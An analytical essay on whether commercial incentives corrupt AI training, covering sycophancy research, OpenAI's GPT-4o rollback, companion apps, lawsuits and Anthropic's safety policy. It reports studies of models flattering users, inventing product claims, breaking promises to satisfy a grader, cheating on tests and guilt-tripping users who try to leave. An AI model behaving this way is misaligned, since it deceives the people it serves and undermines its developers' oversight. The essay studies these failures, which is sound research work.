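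An invented example shows how much the mix of rewards matters. A model agrees with some false belief 40% of the time. The main reward scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, while user feedback scores agreement 0.5 higher than corrections. If feedback has weight w and the main reward has the remaining 1 − w, agreement leads by

0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3.

The lead is negative when w is below 0.375 and positive when w is above it. Training multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 0.4/0.6 (a 40% probability), by e^(β × lead). At β = 5 and w = 0.2, the lead is −0.14 and the multiplier is e^(−0.7), or about 0.5, so agreement falls from 40% to about 25%. At the same β and w = 0.5, the lead is 0.1 and the multiplier is about 1.65, so agreement rises from 40% to about 52%.

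| Weight on user feedback (w) | Agreement's lead in reward | Agreement after training, β = 5 | Agreement after training, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.2 | −0.14 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.375 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 52% | 64% |

User feedback can make agreement score higher than correction even with less than half the weight, because it rewards agreement more strongly than the main reward rewards correction. The weight also matters more when the model is trained harder. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly doubles agreement at β = 5 and more than quadruples it at β = 10.

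The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the user before this stage. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, training at w = 0.5 and β = 5 would have raised agreement to just 1.6%, because a model that nearly always corrects the user has little agreement for the reward to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues traced the lead to the people who compare answers. The standard reward model works with the logarithm of the odds, which gives lopsided preferences more weight, so a simple majority for agreement is not enough to produce the lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters prefer agreement to correction by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer correction by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The nine mild preferences contribute about 0.2 each, or 1.8 in all, and the strong one contributes −2.9, so on average the reward favours correction.

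To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

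The reward favoured correction on most questions, so training on it could make a model more honest on those. The formulas also assume unlimited data and perfect training, which no developer has.

Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for keeping the best of N answers. The frequency of a trait rises by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where g is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and U is the share of possible answers that score no higher than the given one. The same formula applies when a developer releases the best of N independently trained models, with the A/B result in place of the reward. With two candidates, it gives the five-point rise in the invented release example.

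They also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person is more likely to share a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Hired annotators usually judge replies to other people's prompts, while users of a commercial product who tap a heart or a thumbs-up are judging replies to their own.

### Models competing for an audience

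*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model's only reward is an audience's approval. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another model, chose between two versions of each text. The researchers then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning versions, and in some runs also on the audience's stated reasons. Another model checked the trained models' texts for deception and other harms.

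| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The "after" figures come from the runs that included the audience's reasons. In one case, a model told customers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, a model wrote a post that changed a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

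The study's most striking number, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, reflects Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou count increases in harm in nine of ten cases, but the increases were often small. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won barely any more customers. When real people compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in appeal was not limited to the simulated audience.

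This experiment had no developer with a mission, no investors and no review procedure, so its results show that rewarding approval can produce dishonesty even when there is no institution to corrupt. El and Zou note that economists would describe the problem as a market failure, since the harm from the deception falls on the public.

### Models that side with their grader

Besides teaching a model to favor certain answers, a commercial signal might teach it a broader habit of working out what its grader (whatever scores its answers) will reward, and then supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, used versions of the model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety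 training.

A model that acts to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that acts on its developer's intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. To tell these apart, the researchers trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

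The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty instead. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The tendency to side with the grader also grew on average during training across 14 coding tests, where the disputed preferences were mostly harmless matters of style. When the grader was not involved, beliefs about what users or leadership wanted had a fairly constant effect throughout training.

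In a separate test, the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

None of these graders represented a customer, and OpenAI did not release these versions of o3. The results also come mainly from coding, where training usually supplies clear clues about what earns a high score. Still, they suggest that the weight given to each signal in a training objective matters more than it otherwise would. If a model has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards, a developer who adds user approval to the grader gives the model a new goal, which it may pursue in ways that never came up in training.

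### Models that defend their makers

Companies also have an interest in what their models tell people about them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a preregistered study, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models rated how favourable each answer was. The study then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker, after adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means the models entirely defend their own company and entirely condemn the others.

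In tests, models from xAI (0.148), DeepSeek (0.082), Anthropic (0.047) and OpenAI (0.036) showed favouritism, but there was no evidence of it in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. A user would be unlikely to notice effects of this size in a single conversation. At each of the first four companies, the newest model showed the least favouritism. That may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

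Finke and Casper give three possible explanations for the favouritism. A company may have intended it. It may have caused it by accident, for example by training on its own employees' writing. Or the model may have developed it on its own, to protect its maker and so its own position. They point out that Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models ask for even-handedness but also tell the models to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation through their own actions, which could produce favouritism whether or not Anthropic intended it.

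All seven companies would benefit from flattering coverage, but three companies' models showed no sign of it. A commercial interest alone therefore doesn't predict what a model will do. The study measured only the models' answers, so it cannot show whether any company's interest influenced its model through a reward during training.

### Whether preference data cause sycophancy

Several studies from late 2026 question the usual explanation of sycophancy, that models learn to flatter from comparisons in which people prefer flattering answers. If these studies are right, users' feedback may matter less than the two routes suggest.

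Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or flattered someone who asked for personal advice. In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the sycophancy score just before preference training was at least 92% of the score just after. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

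Much of the sycophancy came from pre-training and from fine-tuning on example answers, which developers choose. The fine-tuning data had 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data and included the most sycophantic collections. Yang and colleagues concluded that developers' choices of data may be more to blame than users' tastes.

But other models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of those example answers, so some of the sycophancy could have come indirectly from people's preferences. The preference data also favoured sycophancy, since preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of it in all three model families.

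Part of the disagreement may be about which behaviours to count as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of models from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. If a question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models, which had not yet been trained on any feedback, moved towards B, and they moved further if the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable.

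When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models largely kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The models began giving in as soon as developers fine-tuned them on examples. Preference training then reduced this tendency in one family of models and increased it in another.

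Yao and colleagues argue that this reconciles the earlier findings. Researchers who put the user's opinion in the question found sycophancy in base models, while those who argued with the model found that post-training increased it. The result also fits Shapira's formulas, which describe how a reward changes a model's existing tendencies but not where those tendencies came from.

The third study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined preference data directly. The researchers, who all did the work at Meta, counted agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim called for correction. In three large collections of human comparisons, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The differences were modest, at 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often largest where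 the user was right.

The averages mask opposite results in two of the three collections. When users made invalid moral claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. It was less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which a research team built by recruiting annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Chatbot Arena most resembles the feedback a company gets from its customers. The pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, although the two collections also differ in their questions and answers.

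Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy that don't involve user feedback. They asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded answers that validated users' views. They then trained a small model on instructions that emphasised each value and, separately, on instructions that played it down. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the value. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce this effect, and a random selection gave mixed results. In a different test, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, without further training.

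Together, the three studies make it hard to argue that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They provide much less evidence about what happens when a company adds its customers' reactions to the rewards, because none of them trained a model that way. Han and colleagues did, and the model's answers changed. The three studies also don't rule out the second route. If users return more often to a flattering model, an A/B test will favour it whether the flattery came from pre-training, a badly chosen set of examples or a grader's instructions.

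### A flawed proxy or a corrupted objective

Lessig compares institutional corruption to a magnet that deflects a compass. A compass with a bent needle also points the wrong way, but nobody has corrupted it. Similarly, it can be hard to tell whether a training objective is misdirected because of an outside influence or because of a flaw in its design.

Three hypothetical companies all give user feedback a weight of 0.5, as in the worked example. The first believes that users' ratings are a good measure of quality. When tests show that its model has begun to agree with false beliefs, the company corrects its objective, which was a flawed proxy for quality, by cutting the weight to 0.2, and accepts that some subscribers will leave.

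The second company has told the public that its model will correct users' mistakes. It sees the same test results, and its reviewers ask for the same cut in the weight. The managers refuse because they need to show investors growth before the next funding round, and they overrule the reviewers whenever their advice conflicts with that goal. The weight now stays where it is because the company depends on investors.

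The third company sells characters for entertainment and tells its users so. Its training objective may harm people who take the characters' advice, but it does not depart from any purpose the company has claimed.

All three companies use the same formula, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it. They differ in why the weight is 0.5 and in what happens when someone objects. The second company's objective is best described as a tool of a corrupted institution. Calling the objective corrupted is a convenient shorthand, but it can mislead readers into thinking that an engineer could find the corruption in the code.

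One could argue that a training objective can itself be corrupted, because Thompson's theory is about procedures and a training objective is a procedure. It determines which answers a company will encourage, much as an audit firm's rules determine which accounts it will approve. If outside pressure regularly defeats the procedure's purpose, it seems natural to say that the pressure has corrupted it. Thompson's test could accommodate this, but applying it would still require facts about the company whose procedure it is, such as who can change the weights and what they fear losing.

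Shapira and colleagues draw a related distinction. When a computer can check an answer, as with a mathematical proof, a reward that favours wrong answers is misspecified. When the reward comes from people's preferences, a lean towards agreement may accurately reflect what they preferred. In that case the reward model is working as intended, and the question is why the developer chose to train on approval. Ignorance might excuse that choice at first, but on Miller's account, which counts foreseeable harm as a sign of corruption, it becomes a weaker excuse once the developer has seen test results like those of the second company.

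A distortion can also outlast the dependence that caused it. Suppose a charity with no investors, subscribers or advertisers fine-tunes a model on answers written by a commercial chatbot. Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that the model could inherit the chatbot's flattery along with its knowledge. It might behave exactly like the second company's model, even though nobody has power over the charity. Gowder's word "pollution" would fit this case, and the remedy would be cleaner data.

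To tell the second company from the first, an investigator would need to know the weights before and after the bad test results, who asked for a change, and the reasons the managers gave for refusing.

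## Whether sycophancy is institutional corruption

Outsiders can answer some of these questions about one real decision, OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI published its own account on 2 May, a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how much staff had noticed before the release.

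### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI, engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish the weights.

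The new version did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four unnamed employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back every day. Return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 the company had begun tracking how often people used the product, and that this was "controversial at the time" because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered.

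The last check was hands-on testing by experienced staff, which OpenAI says is meant "to catch issues that automated evals or A/B tests might miss". Some testers said that this version, known internally as HH, felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for the check had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy without recording it as a finding. The difference still matters, because overruling a specific warning is a worse failing than overruling a vague unease.

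OpenAI released HH because users had responded well to it, and later said the release was "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, ruled out sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea got the reply that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

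### The version OpenAI went back to

The earlier version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because that would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

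OpenAI had other warnings that spring. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said these emails put the behaviour "on our radar".

In the same month, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this is a correlation, and lonely people may use ChatGPT more. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the suggestion "fell by the wayside" for months.

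The Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases that journalists collect can't show how common such crises are or how many ChatGPT caused, but they show how serious the consequences of choosing a default model could be.

### GPT-5 and the Code Orange memo

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. From a sample of conversations after the release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

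Some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again because OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose the chatbot's personality.

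OpenAI could have met a target for daily users without flattery, through better search or faster answers. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The message is more revealing than the target because, if the four employees reported it accurately, OpenAI's managers knew that they could lose users by making the model safer, and they set a growth goal anyway.

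### What users reward

If people preferred honest advice, a company seeking their approval would have no reason to flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer such advice. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. When users of a Reddit forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases.

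The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those assigned a sycophantic chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

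Those figures depend on what the sycophantic chatbot was compared with. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite of all three. The study had no neutral chatbot because people had tended to read neutral answers as approval. The 13% is therefore the difference between approval and condemnation, and it measures whether people said they would come back, not whether they did.

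*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with about 33% if style made no difference. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

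A company that picked one default model by this kind of vote would pick the sycophantic one, even though 45% of its users wanted something else. Some users strongly dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts from the second half of 2025 and about 140,000 comments on them. One user tested ChatGPT by proposing bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. But people who were isolated or recovering from trauma often sought affirmation. Redditors who write about sycophancy are not typical users, so the study is better evidence that both groups exist than of how large they are.

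### Chatbots that won't let people leave

Companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with an AI character, have a more direct reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

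In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user in the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, did this in none of its 200 replies. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium add-ons at the time. This is consistent with revenue shaping the product, but a single app isn't enough to tell whether its funding, its legal form or its purpose made the difference. The audit also can't show that the other companies intended the manipulation. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy.

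De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot instead said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five tactics in the experiment kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

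People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of what people want, since it can rise while they are trying to leave. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, which a company that looked only at session length would miss.

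### How sycophantic models are in 2026

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the most recent broad measurement, covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots as of September. The researchers had another model count the considerations for and against the user's position in each answer. On average, every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and agreed with and flattered the participants. Leaning towards the user is not always a fault, because many people bring sensible plans, but the quality of the plans is unlikely to explain why all 102 models did so.

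The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, which is evidence against the worry that A/B tests steadily push the industry towards flattery. Results for a single company can go up and down. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, a small but statistically reliable increase, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

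### The verdict under each test

The release of HH partly fits Thompson's test. Having more users is an institutional gain, and neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI was trying to enrich themselves. It is less clear who received an advantage in return. Users influenced the decision through their ratings and the A/B test, and their reactions outweighed the judgement of the staff who had tested the model. But Keating gained at other people's expense, whereas flattered users bear much of the harm themselves. The best answer may be that users had access that other affected people lacked. A woman whose husband asks ChatGPT who was right in their argument cannot rate its response, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that he will be less likely to apologise to her.

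The link between the gain and the decision is the more convincing part. OpenAI's staff tested models by hand because A/B tests can miss problems, so letting a good A/B result override the testers defeated the purpose of the procedure. But this was one decision, whereas Thompson asks about conditions that tend to subvert a procedure, and nobody had promised the testers a veto. OpenAI has since committed itself to blocking launches over behaviour problems "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If OpenAI lets metrics override its testers again, institutional corruption in Thompson's sense will be much easier to prove.

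On the evidence so far, HH doesn't meet Lessig's definition of institutional corruption. The definition requires a strategic influence, and people click thumbs-up because they liked an answer, not to divert OpenAI from its purpose. Investors do act strategically, and OpenAI needs their money, but neither account shows that an investor asked for a more engaging model or knew that HH existed. The product managers pursued retention deliberately, which could be called strategic, but they work for OpenAI, and if wanting more users were enough, nearly every company with a product team would be corrupt. Lessig's idea of dependence on the wrong people doesn't fit well either, since a chatbot's users are among the people it should depend on.

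Under Warren's test, the question is whether OpenAI was sincere when it told the public that its models should not flatter people. If the managers thought HH met that standard, they made an honest mistake, but if they knew from the Slack channel that it didn't, they publicly claimed to follow a norm while breaking it.

Miller would ask what the staff foresaw or could have avoided. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks" and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was describing concerns that went back to 2020, when OpenAI's staff argued about a companion app that used its technology, and she did not say that anyone foresaw what HH would do. But by its own account, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the release, and it could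 have built a test for it. That probably satisfies Miller's condition that people could have avoided contributing to the harm. The case is stronger for GG, because OpenAI kept using it after Altman publicly called it sycophantic.

Newhouse's test is the hardest to meet because OpenAI would need to owe its users a fiduciary duty, and answering questions doesn't normally create one. Someone who confides in ChatGPT about a marriage or an illness gives OpenAI confidential information, which is one of Newhouse's examples of what a fiduciary may hold. But flattering that person would be a breach only if OpenAI had also undertaken to use the information solely for their benefit.

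### Other explanations

The simplest alternative is that OpenAI made an engineering mistake and quickly corrected it. It began to withdraw HH three days after completing the release, explained publicly what had gone wrong and promised to add tests for sycophancy. In August it released a less validating model that some customers disliked, which a company that put engagement first would have been reluctant to do. An engineering mistake is probably the best explanation of HH itself. It is a less convincing explanation of what came before and after, when GG remained in use and managers treated the safer model's cooler tone as a problem for growth. The promises are also hard to check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

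Market failure explains more of the industry-wide pattern. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one, so they could not tell its advice was worse. Some of the harm also falls on other people, such as the person who doesn't get an apology. Competition won't correct either problem, which is why Cheng and colleagues call for regulation, including audits of models' behaviour before release. All 102 models in the 2026 measurement leaned towards the user, whatever their makers had promised, so a betrayal of purpose can't be the general cause.

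Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that the benefits of good advice may take weeks to appear, while approval is immediate. A developer that trains on approval may be using the only plentiful signal it has. They also argue that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued conversation even when the user would be better off with less of it. On their account, the flawed training signal and the commercial pressure both encourage sycophancy, so it's difficult to say how much each contributes.

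The remaining possibility is that users get what they prefer. Adults may choose comforting company over criticism, and it would be paternalistic to call a developer corrupt for providing it. The lonely Redditors in Noshin and colleagues' work are good evidence for this view, as are the people who missed GPT-4o. But the preference is not very stable. HH won its A/B test, then annoyed the wider public within days. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment did not find its advice more useful, and most of those who stayed with a clingy AI companion were trying to leave.

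Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer an opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. This respects people's choices better than a single sycophantic default does, but it would do little for someone in the middle of a delusion, who is unlikely to opt in.

These explanations can overlap, but they lead one to expect different things in OpenAI's records.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
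|---|---|
| Engineering mistake | Managers did not know that HH was sycophantic, and later versions that failed the new tests never reached the public |
| Market failure | Developers with no public mission behaved in the same way, and users chose differently once they could see the quality of the advice |
| Users' preference | People still chose the sycophantic version after learning what it does, and did not regret it later |
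| Institutional corruption | Managers knew that a version was sycophantic, had a comparable one that was less so, and kept the first because it retained more users |

GG comes closest to the last row. OpenAI's chief executive knew it was sycophantic, and the company kept it. But the reported reason was its ability in mathematics, science and coding, which served users as well as the company. To show corruption, an investigator would need to find that OpenAI could have kept those abilities with less flattery and declined because of the effect on retention. The investigator could also run the same sycophancy tests on versions released before and after the Code Orange memo, and ask whether the staff who test behaviour had blocked anything since. The lack of an industry-wide trend in 2026 is weak evidence here, because a change at one company could easily go unnoticed among 102 models.

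### The lawsuits

All of this assumes the conduct was lawful, which the courts have yet to decide. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, had talked with ChatGPT about suicide in the weeks before he died. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

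Other families also sued, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against the company and paused them until a trial judge could take over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

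In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The judge had "substantial doubt" that a related state case would settle every issue, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Like the order in San Francisco, this ruling concerns how the courts will handle the claims, not whether OpenAI is liable.

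State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes in detail. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same day, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

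In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it was not responsible because it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Miller's question is also about what people foresaw, but OpenAI's argument is narrower. A company may be unable to predict a particular crime and still know that a flattering chatbot is dangerous for some of its users.

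A finding of liability would take the conduct in that case outside Lessig's definition, which covers only lawful corruption. If the states win, OpenAI will look more like one of Newhouse's Frauds, which mislead the public, than like an institution diverted by lawful pressure. But the finding would affect only the conduct the court condemned, and setting a target for daily users would still be legal. Under strict product liability, a jury can also find a product defective without deciding whether anyone was at fault, let alone whether the company had overruled its testers because of an engagement metric.

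The lawsuits may matter more for the documents they bring out. A Georgetown brief by former officials asked in July 2025 what OpenAI had known about sycophancy before the update and who had authorised its release. Plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question managers under oath, so the answers to both questions could come out even if OpenAI wins.

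## Whether the weakening of safety commitments is institutional corruption

Outsiders can follow changes in safety commitments more easily than decisions about a chatbot's tone, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish dated versions of their safety policies. In these policies, the companies describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The policies are largely voluntary, so the companies can rewrite them.

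Signs that a company's safety commitments are eroding can include weaker wording, shorter testing, promised resources that never arrive, resignations by safety staff, and thresholds that the company redefines as its models approach them. Each can have an innocent explanation. Testing may be shorter because it is automated, researchers may leave for better pay, and the company may have worded a threshold badly the first time. An investigator can therefore compare the old rule with the new one, look at the company's reason for the change, and check whether such changes usually save it time or money.

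### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, called for stronger safeguards as models became better able to help cause a catastrophe. PC Gamer later quoted the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress advanced faster than its safety procedures.

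Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, called it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

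Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but the combined result is one they all dislike. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

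Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has not yet contained the risk itself but has strong evidence that all its close competitors have. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

The same version added new duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If the company justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models create similar risks anyway, its board and the trust that elects most of its directors must both approve. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as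 well as all the outsiders rewarded for doing so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, so at least one goal it was free to miss led to real work.

The timing of the February change is more awkward. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. So the company gave up its promise just as keeping it might have become burdensome. We would expect this timing if safety commitments were eroding, but also if the company discovered that the rule was unworkable only when it had to apply it.

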